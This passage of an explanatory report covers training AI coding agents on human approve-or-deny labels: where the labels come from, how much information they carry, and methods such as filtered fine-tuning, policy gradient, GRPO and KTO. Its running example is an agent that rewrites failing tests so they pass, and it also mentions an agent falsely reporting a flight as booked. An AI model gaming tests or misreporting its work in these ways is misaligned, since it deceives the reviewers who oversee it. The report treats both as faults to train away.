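# Training AI agents on human approve-or-deny labels: methods, sample sizes and risks

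## What an approve-or-deny label is and where it comes from

An approve-or-deny label, or binary label, is a yes or no that a person gives to something an AI agent has done or is about to do. Developers collect these labels by asking people to review an agent's work, or from the many products that already ask users for a yes or no. Training on the labels can shift the agent towards what people approved and away from what they refused. The idea is older than today's chatbots. In TAMER, a method from 2009, a person trained an agent by giving feedback on its behaviour. Coding agents, which write and change software, now produce approve-or-deny labels in bulk.

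### Agents, runs and training

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. On its own, the model only produces text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the software around the model a harness. The harness feeds the model inputs, carries out the tool calls it writes and returns the results. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The model writes a command to open a file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with an edit and then a command that runs the tests. This repeats until the model produces a closing message.

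A run, also called a rollout, trajectory or transcript, is the full record of one such attempt, including the instructions, the actions and what each action returned. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of things afterwards. For example, a run can end with a message that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation, and a reviewer who reads only that message will approve a failed run.

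The policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything in the run so far. Because actions are chosen according to these probabilities, two runs at the same task can go differently. Training adjusts the probabilities. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "policy" simply to mean the model being trained.

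Anthropic's *Glossary* defines fine-tuning as training a pretrained model further on additional data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which sets its weights, the numbers inside it. Fine-tuning then changes those weights, usually slightly.

A label can enter training as a number called the reward, such as +1 for an approval and −1 for a denial. Suppose that, when a test fails, the policy repairs the program with probability 0.7 and rewrites the test so that it passes with probability 0.3. In one run the agent rewrites the test, and the reviewer denies the run. For each weight, the training program calculates which direction of change would make that rewrite less probable, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. The probability of rewriting the test might drop from 0.3 to 0.29. This changes the weights rather than adding a rule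 about tests, and because the same weights are used in every other situation, behaviour elsewhere also shifts a little. One label has almost no effect, so a substantial change requires many labels that push the same way.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocompletion this way on the suggestions that programmers accept or reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe the process in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. A developer can also use the labels indirectly, by training a second model on them to predict approval and using its predictions in place of the reviewer's decisions.

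### Permission prompts

Many agents stop before a risky action and wait for a person to approve or deny it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15 of them. They note that one request to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of prompts. Each answer is an action label, which records the person's decision on a single step.

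Claude Code, a coding agent whose permission system Anthropic documents in detail, prompts the user with a proposed command and offers a plain yes, a plain no, and usually a yes that also covers similar commands from then on. A plain yes labels one action. The broader yes ends the prompts for similar commands, so it also ends the labels. If the user types a comment with a no, the agent receives it as the reason and continues working. A no without a comment in the main conversation ends the agent's turn, so the record doesn't show what the agent would have tried next. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt. A company that gathers labels this way therefore gets them only for the actions its settings sent to a person, which are far from a random sample of what the agent does.

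At the prompt, the developer also decides only whether a command may run, so a harmless command deserves a yes even if it is pointless. People also answer these prompts less carefully than they review finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A developer's approval of a command therefore measures something different from the same developer's approval of the resulting code, and a training set that pools the two without marking which is which makes both measurements less clear.

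### Verdicts on finished runs

A run label is one verdict on an agent's whole attempt. The best public record of such verdicts comes from open-source software, where agents submit their work as pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's maintainers either merge or close. Merging can count as approval and closing without merging as denial.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of pull requests from 2025 covering five coding agents. Maintainers accepted between 55.0% (GitHub Copilot) and 85.8% (OpenAI Codex) of the agents' requests, compared with 82.6% of those from human developers. Not all of that spread reflects the quality of the agents, because acceptance also varies with the type of task. Using the same collection, *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran,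 2026) found that maintainers accepted 92% of Codex's documentation changes and 68% of its performance improvements. For Copilot the figures were 61% and 27%. The agents have changed since, but these results still show that an approval rate, the share of runs that receive a yes, can rise or fall because an agent was given different work.

Denials are harder to interpret than approvals. Nakashima and colleagues sampled 654 rejected requests, 109 from each agent and 109 from humans, and had two people read the discussion of each one to find the main reason for the rejection. For 69% of the agents' rejected requests, whoever closed them had left no explanation. The reasons that did appear often had little to do with the code. Another solution was chosen over 9.2% of the agents' rejected requests, and 2.9% were experiments that their creators never meant to merge. Only 1.1% had introduced bugs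 or broken compatibility. Devin, one of the five agents, closes its own requests after a period of inactivity, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of its rejections in the sample. A training set that labels merged requests as approvals and closed ones as denials would count those as human denials, although in many cases no human had denied them.

Judgments of finished work may become more useful as agents take on longer jobs. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an account of how Cursor trains its coding agent, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but "crisper", because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. But each judgment will then have to cover every step that led to the outcome.

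### Behaviour read as a verdict

Much feedback comes from people who weren't trying to judge anything. GitHub announced in 2026 that it would train its models on data from individual Copilot users unless they opted out. The data includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are explicit labels, and outputs that users accepted or modified, which become labels only once someone decides how to interpret them.

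The rule that turns a user's behaviour into a label can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a training set-up for code completion in which pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance. The software records a rejection if the programmer makes some other edit or has not pressed Tab within 10 seconds, even if they only looked away to answer a colleague. Cursor tracks slower signs for its agent, such as whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

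Of these sources, follow-up messages carry the most information and are the hardest to reduce to a yes or a no. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, sorts users' pushback into corrections, rejections (the user undoes or refuses the work) and reports that something is broken. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, has categories for work that the user corrected, rejected, interrupted or redirected. The two schemes can classify the same message differently when a user supplies missing information. *SWE-chat* counts the message as a correction, and therefore as pushback, while *SWE-WhatIf* does not count it as pushback if the agent could not have had the information.

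*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists ways to misread users' messages. When a user asks for a login page with a "remember me" option, gets it, and then asks for automatic login instead, the user has changed their mind and the agent did nothing wrong. When a user writes "Okay" and moves on to a new test, the reply is not an endorsement of the previous one. When a user pastes in an error message without comment, it counts against the agent because the agent's code has just failed. The paper puts the first two cases in a neutral category, which a yes-or-no scheme lacks.

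### What other kinds of feedback ask of the reviewer

A binary label is one of several ways for a reviewer to tell a developer what an agent should have done. The alternatives differ in how much the reviewer has to look at and produce.

| Form of feedback | What the reviewer examines | What the reviewer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | One run or one action | A yes or a no |
| Pairwise preference | Two attempts at the same task | Which of the two is better |
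| Rating | One run | A number on a scale, used the same way every time |
| Written comment | One run | An account of what was good or bad |
| Correction | One run, up to the fault | A better action or text in its place |

Pairwise preferences have been the usual choice for training chatbots. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that each option gives the reviewer something to measure the other against. A person who judges one run alone has to remember the standard and apply it consistently over time. But comparison requires two roughly similar runs, and in many real settings the starting conditions or the task change between runs. For a coding agent at work, a fair comparison would mean restoring the codebase to its earlier state, paying for a second attempt and having someone read both.

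Evidence suggests that single judgements and comparisons measure different things and are not interchangeable. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, both individually and in side-by-side pairs. The two sets of scores implied inconsistent rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that people attend to different qualities when they can see a rival answer. Approval of a run means that somebody found it acceptable, but it may still be worse than an alternative that was never generated.

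Comments and corrections give a developer more information than a label, but they usually take longer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators working on text summaries took about 62 seconds to choose between two, 183 seconds to write feedback on one and 196 seconds to write an ideal summary. The difference is smaller when the reading is hard. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared pairs of long answers to difficult questions. Choosing an answer took 419 seconds, and choosing one and marking the liked and disliked passages took 455, or 9% more, most likely because both tasks required close reading. Good tools also reduce the work. *onPanda* (2026) presents a tool in which annotators fix a model's output at the exact word where it goes wrong, and in production they typed only 0.9% of the final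 text by hand. The three annotators who tested it rated their workload at 3.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 and 6.8 for two other tools. However, agent work made up only about 1% of the production sessions, so the result may not apply to long agent runs.

None of these timings is for a plain yes or no, but they help show how much effort one takes. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a fine-tuning method for outputs marked only as desirable or undesirable, describes such data as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. This is clearly true of by-products such as a merge, a keypress or an answered prompt, which exist whether or not anybody trains on them and don't need a second run for comparison. It is less clearly true of a careful verdict on a long run, where most of the work is reading the record. A reviewer who has just spent seven minutes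 on a run could often add a sentence of explanation with little extra effort.

### A company with 500 reviewed runs

Suppose a company's engineers have reviewed 500 finished runs of a coding agent on the company's own software, approving 300 and denying 200. The 60% approval rate is towards the lower end of the range that Nakashima and colleagues found on public projects. Each task has only one run, so there are no pairs of runs on the same task to compare. If the engineers give reasons as rarely as the people who closed the agents' pull requests, about 138 of the 200 denials have no stated reason.

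The company wants to improve its agent, and these labels are the data it has. It needs to know how to train on them, whether 500 are enough for the improvement it wants, and what the agent might learn from them that the reviewers didn't intend to teach.

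## How much information one yes or no can carry

The company's 500 labels hold at most 500 bits of information about what its reviewers want, and usually fewer. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so less likely answers carry more. If a learner assigns approval a 60% probability, a yes carries 0.74 bits and a no carries 1.32. At 97%, a yes carries only 0.04 bits and a no carries 5.06.

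Averaging over the two answers, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the label's entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

On average, a label can't give the learner more than H(p) bits of information about the reviewers' standard, the rule by which they would approve or deny any run. The information equals H(p), the learner's uncertainty about the label beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the standard, which can't be negative. If a reviewer applies the standard perfectly, the labels carry the full H(p). If a reviewer tosses a coin, the labels have a full bit of entropy but carry no information about the standard. Real reviewers make some mistakes, so their labels fall in between.

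| Approval rate | Ceiling per label (bits) | Ceiling for 500 labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 500 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 485 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 361 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 234 |
| 97% | 0.19 | 97 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 40 |

At the company's 60% approval rate, the labels can carry at most about 485 bits, or 61 bytes, which is roughly one line of plain text. At a 97% approval rate, the maximum would be about 97 bits, 76 of them from the 15 denials.

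Even 485 bits is an overestimate, because the information in each label depends on the approval rate the learner would predict for that particular run. Suppose half the company's tasks are documentation changes that reviewers approve 90% of the time, and half are performance improvements that they approve 30% of the time. The overall rate is still 60%, but a learner that already predicts these two rates gets at most 338 bits from the 500 labels. Near-duplicate runs lower the figure further, since the second verdict mostly repeats the first. Each label is also coarse, because attempts with fundamentally different errors can receive the same reward, as *STRIDE* (2026) points out.

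### Choosing among behaviours the model already has

Whether 485 bits is a lot depends on what training has to learn from them. Suppose it has to identify which of K equally likely behaviours the reviewers want. Since n labels can form at most 2ⁿ patterns, and each behaviour needs its own pattern, n must be at least log₂ K. Ten labels could in principle separate 1,024 behaviours, and twenty about a million. Each label carries less information when most are approvals, so at a 97% approval rate, separating 1,024 behaviours takes at least 51 labels on average.

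Reaching this minimum requires every label to rule out half of the remaining candidates, and labels on real runs rarely do. Ten either-or habits, such as whether the agent runs the tests before it finishes and whether it asks before deleting a file, make 1,024 combinations. Ten verdicts, one on each habit, would identify the right combination. But if the reviewer approves a run only when all ten habits are right, and the agent tries the combinations one after another, the search takes about 512 labels on average. Nearly every label is a predictable no, so the first one carries only about 0.01 bits on average.

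A pretrained model shortens the search because it starts out more likely to produce some behaviours than others. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) measures the bits a policy still needs to solve a problem as minus the logarithm of its chance of success. By this measure, a policy that already repairs the program with probability 0.7, rather than rewriting the test, needs about half a bit for that choice, while one that would succeed once in a million attempts needs about 20 bits. A few labels might therefore be enough to change an agent's habits, even though the same number could never teach it to program.

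Research on mathematical reasoning supports the idea that much of this training selects among existing abilities. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the general name for training on rewards. A small add-on, with 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the original model, raised each original model to the accuracy of its trained version on two mathematics tests. The paper concludes that the original model already had the necessary reasoning patterns.

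However, a developer can't tell from a model's success rate how much ability training can bring out. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive saved versions of OLMo, an openly documented language model. Two versions each initially solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After identical training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

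The log₂ K figure is a minimum. To help estimate how many examples are enough, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derives a limit on how far a fine-tuned model's performance on new tasks can fall below its performance on the training tasks. If the change to the model can be written down in C bits, and training used m tasks, this limit grows roughly as the square root of C/m. A change that takes twice as many bits to describe therefore needs about twice as many tasks for the same guarantee. By compressing the changes severely, Zhu and colleagues obtained guarantees within 6–11% of the models' measured accuracy in four areas, including programming, using tasks with rewards that a program could check.

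A few hundred bits may settle a narrow choice, such as whether a coding agent should rewrite failing tests, but they can't come close to specifying everything the company would want in situations its reviewers never saw. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent capable enough to find extreme ways of maximising whatever objective it receives. A message of k bits can convey at most k bits about what the agent's designer wants, and they prove that, under their assumptions, specifying an objective that is safe for such an agent to pursue would take a prohibitively large number of bits. They make the strong assumptions that the agent knows its environment and maximises the objective perfectly.

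### The argument that reinforcement learning is short of information

Researchers have debated these ceilings mostly in connection with computing costs. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, compares supervised learning with policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In supervised learning, the model learns to reproduce a given text, and every token (a word or piece of a word) provides some information. In policy-gradient training, one reward at the end determines whether the whole attempt becomes more or less likely.

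The limit of one bit per attempt follows from how each update is calculated. The update multiplies a long list of directions, one for each weight, by a single number based on the reward. The list depends only on the attempt and the current model, so any information about which attempts deserve reward has to come through that number. If the number can take only two values, it carries at most one bit, however many billions of weights the update changes. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, works through the proofs.

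Thinking Machines used this count to predict that a very small LoRA could store everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each weight matrix. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits of information. The smallest possible LoRA for that model has 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training all 8 billion weights.

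The true amount may be much lower than 320,000 bits. *sft v rl* considers a simplified setting where each problem has one right answer and the rewards only help to identify it. In that setting, K attempts at the same problem yield at most log₂(K + 1) bits. For 32 attempts that is about 5 bits, which would reduce the total to roughly 50,000 bits.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) divides the bits by the number of tokens the model generates. Late in pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single reward, and an agent on a long task may write a million. On the longest tasks, reinforcement learning would then provide around a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing.

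Weak agents get even less information from each reward. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts gets about 0.011 bits per reward, while a worked solution supplied from outside would provide about 10 bits. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes a similar amount of computing, an agent improving from one success in a million attempts to one in two uses most of that computing while rewards carry almost no information.

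### Few bits about the right thing

One reply is that a reward carries few bits, but they all concern whether the attempt succeeded. Most of the information in ordinary text, such as the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board, has little to do with any given task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) adds that repeated attempts help separate the two kinds of information, because features that affect success are consistently correlated with reward, while the effects of other features tend to cancel out. A model that learns by copying solutions has no such signal, so it has to learn the phrasing along with the method.

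The experiments used TinyLoRA, an add-on that can shrink to a single trainable number. It multiplies a few trained numbers by fixed random matrices and shares the trained numbers across the model's layers. With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Training the model to copy written solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and copying reached 84%.

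The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Elsewhere the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from earlier work, and the version with 13 trained numbers at 91.8%. The gap between 76% and 88.2% suggests that a good part of the larger gain came from something other than better arithmetic, perhaps the form of the answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. But the gains weren't confined to easy problems. Training 13 numbers on harder problems raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training every weight raised it to 55.2%.

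Training on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, so a program checked about 90,000 answers to set 26 bytes (208 bits). That is more than 400 rewards per bit, not counting the repeat runs used to select a learning rate. The result shows that the useful change was small, but it doesn't show how few labels would have been enough to find it. The result also doesn't hold for every model. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) found that add-ons with four or fewer trained numbers improved Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models by at most 1.9 points under the same kind of training.

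Some gains don't come from the labels. Mao and colleagues also trained saved versions of OLmo with rewards assigned by coin toss, which they prove carry no information about which answers are correct. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. A version from slightly earlier in training gained 4.3 points from random rewards and 79.5 from correct ones. Random rewards were unreliable, and at some later points in training they lowered accuracy on average. Still, a company that sees its agent improve after training on 500 labels should train another copy on the same agent runs with the labels shuffled, and attribute only the difference between the two to what the reviewers taught.

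### When the reviewer's time is scarce

For a company that relies on people's verdicts, an hour of an engineer's time may cost far more than the computing for a run. Information per generated token is then a much less useful measure. A run of a million tokens and a run of 10,000 each yield at most one bit, and the important difference is how long each takes to review.

Suppose a careful review takes seven minutes. An hour of reviewing then yields at most 8.3 bits at a 60% approval rate and at most 1.7 bits at 97%. A developer who answers a permission prompt every five seconds could produce up to 140 bits an hour even at 97%, but those answers are about whether a command may run, and hurried answers would carry less information than this maximum. If a person did the checking in the machine-checked experiments, reviewing 90,000 answers at seven minutes each would take 10,500 hours, or about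 five years of full-time work.

The argument about success rates also applies here, and it matters more because every predictable verdict uses up a person's time. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats the choice of what information to seek as a central problem when data is scarce. A company can generate many runs cheaply and show its engineers the ones whose verdicts are hardest to predict. It can also spread reviews over many tasks. Kulkarni and colleagues note that, for measuring how well a model does, one attempt at each problem is the most informative use of a fixed number of attempts, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The company's 500 runs already cover a different task each.

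An unpredictable verdict can still be uninformative. If half of the runs fail because a test server keeps crashing, each label has close to a full bit of entropy but carries almost no information about the agent's choices. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring how much information the result of an attempt shares with the policy's parameters, which is low when luck decides the result.

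The ceiling also applies only to the information the label adds. The record of a run contains file contents, error messages and test results, which a model could learn from without any verdict. Thinking Machines similarly say that the limit of one bit per attempt may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since a method that also learns to predict its surroundings could take in more. This extra information takes the company no reviewing time, but it describes the software rather than what the engineers think of the agent's work.

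### What the ceiling does not show

Training may extract less information than the upper limit allows, or none at all. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) analysed policy-gradient training on right-or-wrong rewards and derived a threshold for the size of each update. Learning converges when updates are below the threshold but performance collapses when they are above it, even though the rewards carry the same information in both cases.

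In a comparison by Kulkarni and colleagues, the choice of training method changed the number of labels needed by a factor of about 50. They trained the same tiny add-ons with the same right-or-wrong checks in two ways. One was GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at each problem. The other tried out settings of the few trainable numbers, recorded what share of problems each setting solved, and used a statistical model to choose the next setting. Averaged over four families of models, the second method passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 checked answers, while a typical GRPO run used 101,000. The gains were small, at 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points for the second method and about 1 for GRPO. The second method also had the advantage of training on the exact measure used in the test, and it fell behind when the add-on had 64 or more trainable numbers.

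In both methods, the model kept generating new answers during training, and a program checked each one. The company instead has 500 verdicts from its engineers on runs from an earlier version of the agent. Unless the engineers review more runs, the company needs a method that can learn from a fixed set of labels.

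## Fine-tuning directly on the labels

Developers have four main ways to train an agent on approve-or-deny labels without first building a second model to predict those labels. Filtered fine-tuning and KTO can learn from a fixed set of labels, such as the company's 500. Policy gradient and group comparison work best when the agent keeps producing new runs and people keep labelling them.

One fault in the company's agent shows how the methods differ. Suppose each of the 500 tasks involved a failing test. In 350 runs the agent repaired the program, and the engineers approved 270 of these and denied 80 for unrelated reasons. In the other 150 runs (30%), the agent rewrote the test to make it pass, which the company wants it to stop doing. The engineers noticed this in 120 runs and denied them, but missed it in 30 and approved them.

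### Filtered fine-tuning

In filtered fine-tuning, the developer discards the denied runs and trains the model to imitate the approved ones. At each point where the agent acted, training makes the action it took there more probable. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make smaller, is

L = −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

summed over every action in the approved runs. Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything in the run before it, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gives to that action.

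The agent rewrote the test in 30 of the 300 approved runs, so a model that imitated those runs perfectly would do so 10% of the time, down from 30%. The denied runs affect training only by being left out, which leaves fewer rewrites to imitate. If the company repeated the process with new runs from the retrained agent and equally observant engineers, the rate would fall to about 3%.

This method is simple, but it ignores denied runs, so the agent learns nothing from them. Training reinforces the 30 overlooked rewrites as strongly as the repairs, and nothing in the data marks the other 120 as bad. The method also changes the agent little when approval is common. At a 97% approval rate, the company would discard 15 runs and train its agent to imitate the other 485, which is nearly everything the agent already did.

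Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on agents that use websites, used filtered fine-tuning mostly as a baseline and found that it tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning. But in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), by Chen, Gul and colleagues, filtered fine-tuning came out ahead in an experiment with live users. Players described abstract shapes, and a model had to select the right ones. The original model then read each player's replies and classified its own earlier actions as having received positive or negative feedback, so players didn't have to give explicit labels.

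The researchers compared filtered fine-tuning, policy gradient and KTO over three rounds of play and retraining, with about 330 games per system in each round. Filtered fine-tuning did best, so they ran it for three more rounds, and the share of games it won rose from 31% to 82%. They brought back the original model for the last round and it won only 33%, so the players hadn't simply become better at giving instructions. The experiment took 7,230 games and cost $11,180.

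Chen and colleagues suggest that negative feedback was less useful because the model had so many possible actions. A denial rules out one selection of shapes but gives little indication of which one was right. The company's example is easier in this respect because an agent that stops rewriting tests has an obvious alternative.

### Policy gradient

Policy gradient uses the denials as well. It changes the weights in the direction

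(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

averaged over runs. Here x is the task, y is the run, r is the reward and b is a number called the baseline. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that run more probable. If r is above b, training moves the weights that way, and if r is below b, it moves them the opposite way.

Suppose an approval earns a reward of 1 and a denial 0. With a baseline of 0, denied runs have no weight, and the first update is the same as in filtered fine-tuning. The baseline is usually the average reward, which is 0.6 for the company, so each approved run has a weight of +0.4 and each denied run −0.6. In general, successes get a weight of 1 − p and failures −p, where p is the success rate (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026). The rarer verdict therefore gets more weight per run. At a 97% approval rate, a denial has about 32 times the weight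 of an approval.

For the company, the 150 runs with rewritten tests have a total weight of 30 × 0.4 − 120 × 0.6 = −60, and the 350 repairs have a total weight of 270 × 0.4 − 80 × 0.6 = +60. Training makes rewriting less likely and repairing more likely, even though the engineers approved some rewrites and denied some repairs.

The baseline doesn't change the average update as long as the runs are on-policy, meaning they came from the version of the model being updated. The probabilities of all possible runs add up to one, so adding the same amount to every reward cancels out on average. The baseline is used to reduce noise. Without it, all 30 overlooked rewrites would push the agent towards rewriting, and only the larger number of approved repairs would outweigh them. In a small batch, chance could easily reverse the result.

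After the first update, the company's 500 runs are no longer on-policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that the baseline then affects what the model learns. Lowering it pulls the policy towards the stored runs. If the company lowered its baseline from 0.6 to 0.4, approvals would have a weight of +0.6 and denials a weight of −0.4. At a baseline of 0, the company would again be imitating the approved runs. A developer can therefore choose a point between the two methods. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes lowering the baseline as adding an imitation term, which keeps the policy near behaviour that the data covers.

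Some restraint of this kind is necessary because the logarithm of a run's probability has no lower limit. Training on stored data can therefore keep lowering the probability of a denied run long after the agent has stopped producing anything like it, and these updates still change weights that other behaviour depends on. To limit this, Chen and colleagues gave negative feedback a reward of only −0.1, against +1 for positive feedback. They also multiplied each negative update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the model took it. If that probability had fallen from 0.3 to 0.03, the update would be a tenth as strong.

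### How Cursor trains its autocompletion

Cursor avoids the problem of old data by constantly collecting new data. Its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. To reduce unwanted suggestions, Jackson and colleagues used policy gradient to teach the Tab model itself when to make no suggestion, rather than training a separate model to hide suggestions that users would probably reject.

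In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance and otherwise show nothing. The model doesn't need to be given the probability, although it presumably learns some internal estimate. The same calculation works for any threshold t, with rewards of 1 − t and −t. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

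The company could use this idea if its agent could hand a task back to an engineer. With rewards of 0.4 for an approved run, −0.6 for a denied one and 0 for handing the task back, the agent would do best to attempt only tasks with more than a 60% chance of approval. But none of the 500 stored runs includes a task handed back, so the agent would have to start handing tasks back before it could learn when to do it.

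Since policy gradient needs on-policy data, Cursor has to release each new version of the model to users before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time, although not all of them lead to a suggestion. An agent whose runs each take seven minutes to review can't collect data at close to this rate.

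The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions per request barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. The reward was designed to do this, but the result isn't evidence that the model became better at writing code. Cursor has since used the same general approach on its coding agent, Composer.

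RLinf built an open version of this training loop but didn't have enough users to supply the labels, so it used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score the completions from 0 to 10. After training on 3,000 examples, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.5. The improvement shows that the training loop works, but it doesn't measure whether programmers would accept more of the completions.

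### Comparing several runs of the same task

A weakness of policy gradient with one baseline for all tasks is that it rewards the agent for getting easy work. An approved documentation change has the same weight as an approved performance improvement, although reviewers approve the first kind far more often. GRPO, the group-comparison method introduced earlier, corrects for difficulty by giving each task its own baseline. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each run's score is

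A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

Suppose the company has its agent attempt one task eight times, and an engineer approves five runs and denies three. Counting approvals as 1 and denials as 0, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each approved run scores +0.77 and each denied run scores −1.29. If the engineer had approved only one of the eight, that run would score +2.65 and the others −0.38, so success on a difficult task counts for more. GRPO also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion.

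When all eight verdicts are the same, every run scores zero and the group teaches the agent nothing. According to *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), the chance of this in a group of G runs is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

where p is the probability that a run on that task succeeds. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Approval rate on the task | Chance that all eight verdicts agree | Labels per group that teaches something |
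|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 8 |
| 80% | 17% | 10 |
| 90% | 43% | 14 |
| 97% | 78% | 37 |
| 99% | 92% | 104 |

A person must label all eight runs in a group to find out whether it is useful. At seven minutes per review, finding a useful group takes about an hour at a 60% approval rate and over four hours at 97%. The company's 60% average could also be misleading. If half its tasks have a 90% approval rate and the other half 30%, about 24% of groups would be unanimous instead of 2%.

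Changing the formula doesn't solve this. *Selective Rollout* (2026) lists several variants of GRPO that calculate the baseline or the scaling differently, and notes that any baseline taken from the group gives zero when all the rewards are the same. DAPO, another variant, replaces unanimous groups with new ones, but only after the agent has finished the runs. With human labels, engineers would already have reviewed those runs too. A company can save more runs and reviews by choosing tasks beforehand on which it expects reviewers to be divided.

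GRPO can't learn anything from the company's existing data. Each task has only one run, so the group average equals that run's own reward and every score is zero. RLinf rejected GRPO because a code-completion request also normally gets only one response and one verdict. If the company started again with a budget of 500 labels, groups of eight would cover only 62 tasks. This is why developers mostly use GRPO where a program can check the answers, or where a model trained on human labels replaces the reviewers.

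### KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for data like the company's, with one output and one verdict for each task. It doesn't need new runs during training. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model, and measures how much more probable each run has become:

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here r is calculated from the two models' probabilities, unlike the reward in policy gradient, which came from the label. It is zero when the two models give the run the same probability, positive when training has made the run more probable and negative when it has made it less probable. KTO then calculates a value v for each run:

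- for an approved run, v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀))
- for a denied run, v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the setting β controls how quickly the curve flattens. The loss is the average of λ − v, using λ_D for approved runs and λ_U for denied ones. Training lowers this loss by moving r above the reference point z₀ for approved runs and below it for denied runs.

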